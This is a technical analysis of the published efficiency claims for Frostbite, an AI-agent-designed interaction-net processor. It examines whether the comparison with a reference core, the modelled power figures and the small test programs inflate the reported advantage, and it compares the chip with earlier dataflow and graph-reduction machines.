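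Sharing also seems to use too little energy to be the main cause. If the network and scheduler take 26 percent of the energy on Fibonacci, as they do in the breakdown, removing them would raise the ratio only from 1.15 to 1.55. Removing them would raise it to 3.66, the average for the other held-out programs without convolution, only if they took 69 percent. The interactions themselves therefore probably account for most of the missing advantage.

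### What the sequential programs could reveal

On a program with almost no parallelism, any advantage has to come from steps that use fewer resources or from fewer stalls. The reports do not give individual results for the four programs in the suite's sequential group. The suite's average ratio of 4.59 is compatible with no gain on these four (a ratio of 1 for each), in which case the other 21 programs would need to average 6.1.

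SHA-256 would be a demanding test because it uses the same values many times, and a net has to duplicate a word for every additional use. A conventional core can read a register repeatedly without using up its contents. The algorithm splits a file into blocks and processes each in 64 rounds, and each round mixes eight 32-bit words. In the standard form, a round takes 26 operations, such as additions and rotations, and a conventional core also needs about two loads, for a total of about 28 instructions.

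| Work in one SHA-256 round | Number | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on two changing values | 18 | 36 |
| Operations on one changing value | 8 | 8 |
| Duplications | 17 | 17 |
| Total | | 61 |

If Frostbite rewrites one pair at a time, an interaction must use less than 46 percent of an instruction's energy for the chip to save any energy on SHA-256. The SHA-256 round also has little work that four tiles could usefully share. Some of its operations are independent, but a dual-issue core can already run two at once, and sending single operations to other tiles would use more energy.

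Huffman decoding would test how the design handles unpredictable branches. Huffman coding gives common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones, so a decoder cannot locate the next code until it has finished the current one. If the decoder follows a tree one bit at a time, each branch depends on a bit that is hard to predict. A conventional core often mispredicts the branch and discards work, while a tile can wait for the bit and then take the correct branch.

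A high ratio on Huffman coding and a low one on SHA-256 would therefore suggest that Frostbite gains from avoiding wrong guesses. High ratios on both would be good evidence that it uses fewer resources for each step. A high ratio on Huffman coding alone would be more convincing than one on SHA-256 alone, because Huffman coding was in the held-out set, whereas the agents could tune the design for SHA-256. If both ratios were close to 1, the advantage would depend mainly on programs with enough parallel work to fill the tiles.

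## The case that the comparison produces much of the advantage

Both headline ratios compare Frostbite with a single reference core, so anything that put that core at a disadvantage would make Frostbite look better. Faisal and TechSpot both raise this concern, although neither quotes an outside chip designer. Faisal takes the result to mean that Frostbite beat one undisclosed baseline in simulation, not that it beats the fastest CPU on sale. A sceptic could go further and argue that a better-chosen rival, or the same one with better settings, would have removed most of the lead.

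### Four tiles against one core

A quad can run work on four tiles at once, while the reference core presumably ran each program as a single thread, one sequence of instructions. The quad's advantage may simply come from this parallelism.

Using more reference cores in the comparison would not have changed either ratio much, though. Four reference cores sharing a program perfectly would finish it in a quarter of the time but draw four times the power and occupy four times the area, so performance per watt and performance per area would stay the same. Real programs rarely divide perfectly, so the four cores would probably do slightly worse than one on both measures. The mismatch in core count matters mainly for raw speed. The quad's inferred speed is 7.76 times that of one reference core but at most 1.94 times that of four, and those four would take up 4.5 times the quad's area.

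Architect Labs can also reply that Frostbite extracted the parallelism without the programmer's help. It makes this point about five queens, which nobody reworked to run in parallel. But someone still had to write the program in Vine, and rewriting an existing C program in Vine may take as much work as adding threads to it. The Fourier transform, the radix sort and the LU program also follow SPLASH-2, a collection written for parallel machines with shared memory. Versions already divided among threads therefore exist, and running them on several conventional cores would take little extra effort. The reply is stronger for programs such as JSON parsing, which are awkward to split by hand.

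### Other uses of the same area

The objection is stronger if the designer of the conventional chip may also reallocate the area. Frostbite's agents could allocate about 0.8 square millimetres however they liked, whereas the reference core's design was fixed.

Simply using smaller cores would not help. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the single-issue CVA6 was only 6 percent smaller than the dual-issue version and completed about a quarter fewer instructions per cycle. A chip filled with single-issue cores would therefore do about a fifth less work per unit of area at the same clock speed.

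Cutting the caches could help a lot, because they filled about 60 percent of that dual-issue core. The table assumes that the reference core divides its area the same way, that each core still runs at full speed with less cache, and that the work splits perfectly.

| Cache kept by each core | Cores in the area of one reference core | Frostbite's lead in performance per area |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 8.77 |
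| A quarter | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| None | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The last row is only a limiting case, since a core without nearby memory would spend most of its time waiting. But the middle row is plausible if the test programs fit in small caches, and it would remove almost half of the advantage.

VerCore, the small processor Verkor's agent designed, suggests a more radical alternative. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, it scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. At 1.48 GHz and the 1.5 cycles per instruction its brief allowed, VerCore would complete about 0.99 billion instructions per second. A 1 GHz reference core would complete about 0.94 billion if it matched the dual-issue core that Fu and colleagues tested.

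Eight VerCores would then be enough to match the quad's inferred speed. Each occupies 0.003 square millimetres without caches, so fitting eight into the area of a quad would leave almost 0.1 square millimetres per core for memory.

This calculation favors the small cores. It assumes that every program splits into eight equal parts and that no core waits for memory more than the limit allows. A core this small probably also lacks floating-point circuits, which a Kalman filter or a finite element program would normally use. And the comparison does not cover energy. Still, even if each core ran at only half the assumed speed, sixteen would fit comfortably. The 8.77 therefore shows that Frostbite uses area better than one particular core, but it is weak evidence that no conventional arrangement could do as well.

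The most ordinary use of extra area would be a vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once. EvoBench, which compares 55 families of processors on 24 short numerical loops, separates loops that suit vector units from loops that branch a lot or in which each step needs the previous result. Loops of the second kind benefit only from shorter delays, better branch prediction and deeper out-of-order execution. The inner product, which multiplies two rows of numbers item by item and adds up the results, is one of the loops that suit vector units. Matrix multiplication and convolution consist largely of inner products.

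Convolution has the highest published ratio of any program, 23.12. Hameed and colleagues cut the energy of video encoding sevenfold with vector instructions and other general-purpose improvements. If the reference core ran convolution without these improvements and would have gained as much from them, adding them would reduce Frostbite's lead on that program to 3.3.

The effect on the averages would be smaller, since many of the programs would not gain. Suppose vector instructions would have cut the reference core's energy use to a third on eight of the 25 programs: matrix multiplication, ChaCha20, the Fourier transform and option pricing in the search set, and convolution, principal component analysis, clustering and the LU solve in the held-out set. The overall lead in performance per watt would fall from 4.59 to 3.2, and the held-out lead from 3.83 to 2.9. The reports do not state whether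 the reference core has a vector unit, or whether the compiler used it.

### What a small in-order core is for

The reference core belongs to the same class as Arm's Cortex-A55, a dual-issue in-order core announced in 2017, though the reports do not identify it as a Cortex-A55. Designers of these small cores accept modest speed in return for low power and a small area. Phone makers combine several of them with larger out-of-order cores on one chip. The operating system runs light work, such as playing music or checking for messages, on the small cores and switches to a large one when the user is waiting for an app to open.

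It is fair to call such a rival modest for its speed, but less fair for the two ratios Architect Labs published, because these cores are efficient and small. The C910, the out-of-order core that Fu and colleagues tested, completed 71 percent more instructions per cycle than their dual-issue core and was 65 percent larger. Against a rival that was faster and larger than the reference core by the same proportions, at the same clock speed, the quad's lead in speed would fall from 7.76 to 4.5, while its lead in performance per area would fall only from 8.77 to 8.5.

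The effect on performance per watt is harder to predict. Out-of-order cores usually use more energy per instruction, so Frostbite's figure of 4.59 would probably rise against a wide server core. But the C910 was more energy-efficient than both in-order cores at higher clock speeds, so a moderately sized out-of-order core could be harder to outperform on this measure.

Very large cores give up efficiency for speed, and one of them might be faster than the quad. A server core that completed three instructions per cycle at 3 GHz would execute 9 billion per second. The quad's inferred speed corresponds to about 7.3 billion if the reference core runs at 1 GHz. A buyer who needs one program to finish as soon as possible could reasonably choose the server core, even though it would probably do much worse on both published ratios.

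The choice of a small core for comparison weakens the company's broader claims more than its numbers. Architect Labs presents Frostbite as a step-function gain after years in which single-core performance had largely stalled. That argument is about the fastest processors, and a test against a small in-order core cannot show that Frostbite has overcome the stall, because ordinary out-of-order cores were faster than small in-order ones throughout that period.

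The missing name is a separate problem because dual-issue, in-order cores can differ widely in quality, and outsiders cannot look up independent tests of this one. The legal reasons for withholding the name may involve a licence, since licences for commercial core designs can restrict the publication of test results. If so, the company would have the core's design files and could run them through the same tools and manufacturing process as Frostbite, which would be about the fairest comparison available. This is a guess, however, and the reports do not describe how the company set up the reference core.

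### Settings that can shift the ratios

Even when the reference core is well chosen, a comparison depends on how both cores are set up. The reports give far more detail about Frostbite than about the reference core.

| Setting | Frostbite | Reference core |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 7 nanometres | Not given |
| Clock speed | 800 MHz at synthesis, 500 MHz in the final layout | Not given |
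| Supply voltage | Not given | Not given |
| Area | 0.792 mm² with four tiles and four L3 nodes | 0.895 mm², contents not given |
| Compiler | Developed together with the chip | Not given |
| Vector instructions | Not given | Not given |

The compiler affects both ratios. A compiler can translate a program literally, writing every variable back to memory after each statement, or it can take longer and find ways to keep values in registers and skip unnecessary work. If poor settings made the reference core execute twice as many instructions as it needed to on every program, correcting them would roughly halve both of Frostbite's leads, to about 2.3 in performance per watt and 4.4 in performance per area. A fair comparison would require as much effort on the reference core's code as the agents put into Frostbite's compiler, perhaps with the same agents choosing the compiler settings and rewriting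 the slowest loops.

The energy needed to switch a circuit grows with the square of the supply voltage. Higher clock speeds generally need a higher voltage because transistors switch faster at higher voltages. If the reference core ran at 0.9 volts and Frostbite at 0.7, that difference alone would make the reference core use 1.65 times as much energy for the same switching. Matching the voltages would then reduce Frostbite's lead from 4.59 to 2.8.

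A fast clock would also have made the reference core finish sooner, though, which would have raised its performance per area. A slow clock at a low voltage would have saved energy but lowered the core's performance per area. The company therefore could not have picked one clock speed that favored Frostbite on both ratios, so clock speed is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Frostbite's efficiency and area advantages could look larger than they are if the core it was compared with was made in an older manufacturing process. Older processes make larger transistors that take more energy to switch, and a core already in manufactured chips may well come from one. The company might have scaled the core's figures to 7 nanometres, or laid the core out again in the newer process, but the reports mention neither.

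The reference core's area is a reason to take this possibility seriously. At 0.895 square millimetres, the core is roughly 300 times as large as VerCore without caches. The ability to start a second instruction per cycle explains almost none of this, since it added only 16.5 percent to CVA6's circuits outside the caches. Most of the difference must come from caches, floating-point or vector units, a more elaborate design in general, or an older process. Each has a different implication for the lead of 8.77. For example, if half of the area were a second-level cache that the small test programs never needed, leaving it out would cut the lead to 4.4. Counting the reference core's caches is reasonable in principle, because Frostbite's area includes its L3 nodes. But Frostbite may have been sized for the test programs and the reference core for much bigger ones.

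These corrections multiply, so with vector instructions on eight programs and matched voltages, the 4.59 would fall to about 2. If the reference core also came from a process that used twice the energy, the advantage would disappear. Nothing in the reports suggests that all three problems occurred together. Architect Labs also has a commercial reason to avoid them, because it wants to sell design software to chipmakers, whose engineers would ask about these settings. But the published details do not rule out any of the three, so the size of the advantage is much less certain than the two decimal places in 4.59 imply.

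### How engineers estimate power before manufacture

After a simulation counts how often each wire switches, a second tool calculates the energy per switch. It calculates each wire's capacitance, the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt, from the wire's length and surroundings in the layout. Each time a wire goes from low to high, it draws energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the supply voltage.

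On a chip that runs at 0.7 volts and 500 MHz, a wire with a capacitance of 2 femtofarads (quadrillionths of a farad) draws 0.98 femtojoules each time its voltage rises. If that happens in one cycle out of ten, the wire rises 50 million times per second and draws 49 nanowatts. A million such wires would draw 49 milliwatts. The tool adds up the power for all the wires, then uses tables from the factory to add the energy used inside each gate and memory block, and then adds the leakage.

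Every step of the power estimate can introduce errors. The simulation may cover only a few thousand unrepresentative cycles. If it ignores delays, it misses the energy of glitches, which occur when two signals reach a gate at slightly different times and its output flicks up and down before settling. Leakage rises with temperature, so a chip that runs hotter than the engineers assumed will leak more than they estimated. Guessing wire lengths before layout would be a serious source of error for Frostbite, because the clock takes 41 percent of the energy and the tools build the clock network only during layout. The reports do not state whether the power figures come from before or after layout, and they give no margin of error.

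An error in the power model could erase Frostbite's lead by itself only if the processor drew 4.59 times the predicted power. If it drew 20 percent more than predicted, its lead would fall from 4.59 to 3.8, and if it drew 50 percent more, to 3.1. If the network and scheduler, which depend heavily on long wires between tiles, used twice the predicted energy, the lead would fall to 3.6.

If the company modelled both chips with the same tools, part of any error would cancel. For example, if real power were 30 percent above the estimate for Frostbite and 10 percent above it for the reference core, Frostbite's lead would be 3.9 times, compared with 3.5 times if only Frostbite's estimate were wrong. TechSpot writes that every power figure comes from models, but this may refer only to Frostbite's figures and not the reference core's.

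The comparison for the company's earlier accelerator, Redwood, is a reason for caution because it set an estimate against a measurement. R&D World reports that Architect Labs used measurements from the FPGA prototype to calibrate an estimate for a chip made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, then compared that estimate with a measured NVIDIA product, the Jetson Orin Nano. Any error in the estimate would affect the result. The measurement of the finished product may also include things the estimate leaves out, such as losses in the power supply. NVIDIA announced a successor to the Jetson in the same week as R&D World's report, so the choice of rival was an issue there too.

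Architect Labs acknowledges that checking its Frostbite figures would take several "tapeout loops", and Faisal reports that it plans to carry some out. In each loop, engineers would send a finished layout to the factory (the tapeout), measure the chip that comes back, find where the model was wrong, and correct the model or the design.

Publishing before that stage is normal, though these numbers received unusual attention. As *When Classical Architecture Design Loops Break* explains, computer architects routinely build a model, simulate it, study the result and revise the design before moving on to implementation and final checks. Modelled figures are good enough for choosing between designs, but less suitable for a public claim about a rival that nobody else can examine.

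Outsiders might be able to improve on the comparison before a chip is manufactured, if Architect Labs publishes Frostbite's RTL as planned. They could lay out a quad and an open-source dual-issue core, such as the upgraded CVA6, in the same process and at the same voltage, then run the same programs on both with the compiler's best settings. The power figures would still come from models, but the settings would be public and any remaining errors would affect both designs similarly.

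## The case that the advantage is limited to small programs

Even a perfectly matched comparison would cover only the 25 programs in Architect Labs' suite. These are short routines, and some use very little data. Frostbite may be better than the reference core on such programs and still lose much of its lead on larger ones. Its main savings depend on keeping data next to the circuits that use it, which is easy when there is little data.

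### Why the programs are small

Architect Labs shrank its three SPLASH-2 programs (the Fourier transform, radix sort and LU) 64-fold for exploratory work, probably to save simulation time. If a full-size program took 100 million clock cycles and a detailed model of the chip simulated 10,000 cycles per second, one run would take almost three hours. Testing 58 design ideas on ten such programs would then take 67 days on one computer. With programs one sixty-fourth as long, the same tests would take about 25 hours.

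Shrinking a program's input can reduce the amount of computation even more than the amount of data. The number of steps in LU grows with the cube of the matrix's side length, so a matrix with sides one-eighth as long has 1/64 as many entries and takes about 1/512 as many steps.

Designers normally test with small inputs while a design is still changing. SPEC CPU 2026, the latest version of the industry's standard processor benchmark, has three input sizes for each program, but only the largest counts towards official scores, according to *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor* (2026). Architect Labs apparently used its shrunken programs for the final evaluation too.

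### When data outgrows the local memories

SPLASH-2's usual defaults are 65,536 complex numbers for the Fourier transform, a 512-by-512 matrix for LU and about a million keys for the radix sort. The table is based on the assumptions that Architect Labs divided these amounts of data by 64 and that each number takes 32 bits. As estimated earlier, a net that stores its data as a balanced tree needs about four times as much room as an array.

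| Program | Shrunken, as array | Shrunken, as tree | Full size, as array | Full size, as tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | 8 KB | 32 KB | 0.5 MB | 2 MB |
| LU | 16 KB | 64 KB | 1 MB | 4 MB |
| Radix sort | 64 KB | 256 KB | 4 MB | 16 MB |

Frostbite's memory capacity is unknown, but the quad's area limits it. One bit of memory takes about 0.027 square micrometres in a dense 7-nanometre process, so the quad's 0.792 square millimetres could hold at most 3.7 megabytes if it contained nothing else. If memory took up half the quad, and half of that went to wiring and control circuits, the capacity would be about 0.9 megabytes. All three shrunken programs would then fit as trees, but none of the full-size ones would.

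When a net no longer fits, the chip has to fetch nodes from main memory, typically in blocks of 64 bytes. A conventional core reading an array in order gets 16 numbers from each block, but a net needs four blocks for 16 numbers if its nodes are stored together, and up to 16 blocks if they are scattered.

Suppose the reference core uses 100 units of energy on a job that fits on the chip. Frostbite would use about 26, based on its held-out average of 3.83. Now suppose the data no longer fits on either chip, and the reference core uses another 20 units, an illustrative figure, to fetch data from main memory.

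| Blocks Frostbite fetches, relative to the reference core | Frostbite's energy | Reference core's energy | Frostbite's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 46 | 120 | 2.6 |
| Four times as many | 106 | 120 | 1.1 |
| Sixteen times as many | 346 | 120 | 0.35 |

Frostbite's lead shrinks even in the first row, because both totals now include the same extra amount. The lower rows apply to programs that read data in order. On a program that jumps around in memory, such as a search of a large network, the conventional core also wastes most of each block, so Frostbite's disadvantage would be smaller.

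Frostbite might keep more of its speed than of its efficiency. A fetch that takes 100 nanoseconds lasts 50 cycles at 500 MHz. An in-order core soon stalls during such a fetch, but a Frostbite tile can rewrite other active pairs while it waits, if it has any.

### Tuning to programs and tuning to size

The drop from 6.02 on the search set to 3.83 on the held-out set is the main published evidence on how well the design carries over to new programs. Most of the lead remained, which is fairly reassuring about new algorithms. However, the held-out programs are fairly similar to the search programs. Merge sort is in one set and quicksort in the other, and both matrix multiplication and convolution consist mainly of long sums of products.

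The held-out set is much less informative about program size. If the agents made the local memories just large enough for the search programs, held-out programs of similar size would fit too, and their average would benefit fully from that tuning. If the lead shrank by the same proportion on large programs as it did on the held-out set, it would be about 2.4. Nothing published indicates whether the real loss would be smaller or larger.

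### How SPEC CPU 2026 differs

*SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark suite's designers favoured production software over small purpose-built tests. The suite's 52 benchmarks include a chess engine, the SQLite database, the Python interpreter and the GCC compiler. The GCC benchmark contains 3.8 million lines of code and exercises 326,000 of them. In the part of the suite that runs many copies of a program at once, each copy has a memory footprint of 2 gigabytes, more than 500 times what a quad could hold if it were all memory. The large multi-threaded programs have a footprint of 64 gigabytes.

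Large programs also need room for their code. In *SPEC CPU2026*, Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark suite on nine server processors. On its integer programs, the instruction cache nearest the core missed 2.26 times per thousand instructions, about twice the rate for the 2017 version. Frostbite spends only 6 percent of its energy on handling instructions, but that may be because small programs let each tile keep all the net descriptions it needs. At just 10 bytes per line of code, descriptions of the code that the GCC benchmark exercises would take 3.3 megabytes, and tiles would have to keep fetching them from further away.

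Li and colleagues also measured a dense matrix multiplication, the same kind of program as one in Frostbite's search set. They calculated the distance between programs from 19 characteristics, such as cache misses and the share of branches. The matrix multiplication was 3.72 units from the nearest SPEC CPU 2026 program, whereas SPEC programs were typically 1.0 unit from their nearest neighbours. A good result on matrix multiplication is therefore weak evidence that a processor will run a compiler or a database well.

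Software that coordinates AI agents, a growing use of processors, closely resembled SPEC programs such as the Python interpreter and a network simulator, and was less like a short numerical routine. In some agent systems, running tools on the CPU takes up to 90.6 percent of the total time, according to Nexithon Technologies.

Testing Frostbite on programs like these would not require all of SPEC CPU. Li and colleagues found that four or five programs from each of the suite's four groups preserve at least 96.4 percent of the full suite's behaviour. But the suite is written in C, C++ and Fortran, so someone would have to rewrite even those programs in Vine.

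### The missing software

A program that sorts a few thousand numbers can run without an operating system. Larger programs usually rely on one to open files, allocate memory and keep other programs from reading their data. Architect Labs has so far only planned an early version of an operating system for Frostbite.

Supporting an operating system could also take area and energy. Processors that run Linux normally have circuits that translate each memory address a program uses and check whether the program may access it. If the reference core includes such circuits and Frostbite does not, adding them would reduce Frostbite's advantages in area and energy efficiency. Frostbite might need less of this hardware, because a net cannot reach data unless a wire leads to it. That protection would depend on the compiler never producing a faulty or malicious net.

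Frostbite lacks x86 and Arm software, which limits it even where the hardware would do well. TechSpot contrasts it with VerCore, whose RISC-V instruction set already had software. Frostbite could run existing programs through an emulator, but each emulated instruction would take many interactions, which would probably cancel the savings. Coding agents could do much of the translation into Vine and check the results against the original program, although they would have to redesign any shared data structures. nilscrm expects that programmers using interaction nets will have to think about parallelism, for example to avoid unnecessary copies.

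These limits matter less for a device that runs one small program for years. A sensor that applies a Kalman filter to its readings doesn't need GCC or gigabytes of memory. A chip restricted to such jobs could still be useful, though it would be a much narrower achievement than a new general-purpose processor.

### Dataflow machines

Earlier machines with explicit dependencies also did well on suitable programs. In *The Manchester Prototype Dataflow Computer*, Gurd, Kirkham and Watson (1985) described a machine in which each value carried a tag identifying, for example, the loop iteration it belonged to. A matching unit held an operation's first input until the second arrived with the same tag, then sent the operation to a free arithmetic unit. Gurd and colleagues reported impressive speed-ups for programs with enough parallelism, on a machine large enough for realistic applications.

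The matching unit had to search through waiting values quickly enough to supply all the arithmetic units. Designers of the period never fully solved this problem or the problem of distributing ready operations among many units.

Too much parallelism also caused trouble. A search that splits in two at each of 20 levels ends with about a million branches, and a machine with a few dozen arithmetic units could run out of memory by pursuing them all at once. Software controls on the order of work proved inadequate, so the Manchester team added a Throttle Unit to manage the workload. According to *Self-Regulation of Workload in the Manchester Data-Flow Computer*, dataflow researchers were the first to encounter the problem of excessive memory use.

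MIT's Monsoon, from around 1990, avoided the search for matching values. Each function call got its own block of memory, in which the compiler reserved a slot for each operation with two inputs. The processor stored the first input to arrive in that slot and retrieved it when the second arrived. *The epsilon Dataflow Processor* (Grafe, Davidson and colleagues, 1988) presented a processor that also matched inputs directly. Its prototype was three times as fast as a 20 MHz transputer, a chip for parallel computing, despite a slower clock.

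Monsoon's developers reported more than sevenfold speed-ups on eight processors for most of the programs they studied, but a single Monsoon processor took up to three times as many cycles as a conventional processor running equivalent C or Fortran code. Fixing the matching problem did not remove the overhead of very small steps. Neither the Manchester machine nor Monsoon became a commercial processor. Out-of-order cores use the same principle on a small scale.

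Arrays were difficult too, because dataflow languages let a program set each value only once. If changing one item means copying the whole array, changing all 1,024 items one by one means copying about a million items. MIT's researchers used special arrays in which a program could write each item once and a read waited until the item was available. A tree like Vine's is another compromise. It needs about 10,000 node updates to change all 1,024 items, compared with 1,024 stores on a conventional core.

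The tree's overhead grows slowly with the number of keys. A path through it has 14 levels for 16,384 keys and 20 for a million, so each update takes only about 43 percent more steps in the full-size radix sort than in the shrunken one. Running out of local memory threatens Frostbite's lead much more than the longer paths do.

### Graph-reduction machines

Graph reduction runs a functional program by storing it as a graph and repeatedly replacing function calls with the functions' bodies. Several pointers may lead to one node, so the machine can share data that an interaction net would have to duplicate. Because of this sharing, the machine needs garbage collection, though often less than one might expect. SKIM, a machine from the 1980s, could immediately reuse about 70 percent of the memory cells it had used because only one pointer led to each.

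GRIP, built at University College London in the late 1980s, connected many ordinary microprocessors to memory units that held the graph. Any processor might need any part of the graph, so moving data over a shared bus was much of the work. GRIP remained a research machine. Its designers continued their work in software for running Haskell, a functional language, on parallel computers, and *CPU-less parallel execution of lambda calculus in digital logic* (2026) cites it.

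The Reduceron is more comparable to Frostbite, although it has only one processor. *The Reduceron reconfigured and re-evaluated* (Naylor and Runciman, 2012) describes a version built on an FPGA with several memories that it can access at once. It applies each of its six rewrite rules in a single clock cycle, whereas a conventional core needs many instructions to take apart one expression in memory and build the next.

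Naylor and Runciman tested the Reduceron on 16 programs, the longest of which had 551 lines. It ran them 7 to 20 times as fast as MicroBlaze, a small conventional core on the same FPGA, with a geometric mean of about 12, although MicroBlaze's clock was more than twice as fast. The MicroBlaze programs came from an experimental compiler, however, and Naylor and Runciman predicted that a mature one would roughly halve the lead. With that mature compiler, a 3 GHz desktop PC ran the programs four to five times as fast as the Reduceron.

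The PC's clock was 31 times as fast, so the Reduceron did six to eight times as much work per cycle. Part of the Reduceron's disadvantage came from running on an FPGA, and a custom chip could have run faster. But the results show that a specialised machine can be much faster than a small core and still slower than a PC.

Two of the Reduceron's smallest leads over MicroBlaze were on Fibonacci (8.6) and n-queens (6.8). Both programs do a lot of simple arithmetic, which the conventional compiler handled well. Something similar may explain why Frostbite's ratio on Fibonacci was only 1.15.

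Memory limited these tests as well. The Reduceron had 462 kilobytes for program data and MicroBlaze had 176, all on the chip, and neither machine ran a program that needed slower external memory for its data. On one program, MicroBlaze spent 52 percent of its time on garbage collection, compared with 15 percent for the Reduceron, partly because MicroBlaze had less memory.

The 2012 Reduceron was 5.5 times as fast as the 2007 version. Its designers had hoped this speedup would bring it close to a PC, but by then PCs and their compilers had also improved. Naylor and Runciman describe the same pattern in the 1980s, when designing unusual hardware was slow and uncertain and mass-market machines kept getting faster and cheaper.

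Heron, a successor to the Reduceron, has since narrowed the gap. Its co-designer Stewart writes in *Recent functional architecture projects* (2024) that the Reduceron strongly influenced it. Running at 193 MHz on an FPGA, Heron performed up to six times as many reductions per cycle as compiled Haskell on a conventional processor, according to *Heron* (2024). It ran five benchmarks faster than a 1.9 GHz Intel i3 laptop chip and used only 2 percent of the FPGA, which leaves room for many cores.

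Heron's designers still regard memory as the main obstacle for larger programs. *Hardware Acceleration of Functional Languages (HAFLANG)*, UKRI's public description of the project, says that cache misses and slow memory access quickly become the bottleneck for medium and large functional programs. The project addresses this with a specialised memory system, and the team has also built a garbage collector in hardware. The project aims to double the throughput of compiled Haskell on a conventional multicore processor while using a quarter of the energy.

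### Interaction nets in software

Taelin also tested HVM2, the system that runs Bend programs, on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. It reached 74 billion interactions per second, 185 times the 400 million of a single Apple M3 Max thread, but it used 32,768 threads, which averaged only about 2.3 million each.

Such rates are less impressive next to ordinary compiled code. HVM2 takes about ten cycles of a 4 GHz core for one interaction. If the core completes three instructions per cycle, it can run about 30 compiled instructions in that time. A SHA-256 round needs about 28 instructions or, by the earlier count, 61 interactions, so one HVM2 thread would take about 65 times as long as compiled code. SHA-256 could not achieve HVM2's best speed-up, which is 13-fold on 16 threads, but even then it would take about five times as long.

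Software can therefore need many cores to match one core running ordinary code. HVM2's results suggest that parallelism alone is not enough if each interaction takes too long. They do not imply that Frostbite is slow, because dedicated rewriting circuits address this overhead.

Bend also restricts which programs people can write. The programmer tromp notes that the simple translation from lambda calculus (a formal notation for functions) to interaction nets changes the meaning of some programs. Bend covers a large subset of programs for which the translation works.

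### Which old difficulties Frostbite addresses

Frostbite's design contains answers to several of these problems.

| Difficulty | Frostbite's answer | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Matching waiting values | A wire leads directly from a node to its partner | Waiting nodes still take up memory |
| Distributing ready work | Each tile has its own list, and idle tiles take work from neighbours | The network and scheduler use 26% of the energy |
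| Too much parallelism | Work moves only when a tile is idle | Memory use depends on the order in which tiles work |
| Poor locality | Small memories sit next to the rewriting circuits | Large nets do not fit |
| Costly arrays | None reported | Updates may require many interactions |

Having each tile always continue with its newest branch could be a good answer to excess parallelism. In the search with 20 levels, a tile that does this has only about 20 other branches waiting, instead of a million. For a large class of programs, software that combines this order with work stealing needs at most four times as much memory on four workers as on one. Frostbite could have the same memory limit without a Throttle Unit if its tiles use this order.

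Taking work only from neighbours also helps locality, since stolen work moves one link at a time, but it does not add memory. Larger inputs, however, often create more parallelism. In the Tendrils demonstration, lists ten times longer gave about ten times as many ready steps. A large program might therefore keep a big Frostbite grid busier than the small test programs could, provided the grid can get data quickly enough.

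Designing the compiler and the hardware together is another advantage, because the agents can change an instruction and the code that uses it at the same time. The combination also works on held-out programs that the agents did not tune it for. AI design could also weaken the historical pattern that Naylor and Runciman describe. If agents can redesign a chip quickly, a specialised processor no longer has to fall behind while engineers spend years on the next version. But manufacturing would still take time, and agents can improve conventional processors and compilers too.

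The planned FPGA service could test the effect of size before anyone manufactures a chip. Users could sort 16,384 keys, then a million, and compare the cycles per key. If longer tree paths were the only problem, that number should rise by no more than about 43 percent. A much larger rise would suggest that the memory system was also slowing the sort. For the test to be valid, the FPGA's memory would have to take about as many clock cycles to respond as the finished chip's.
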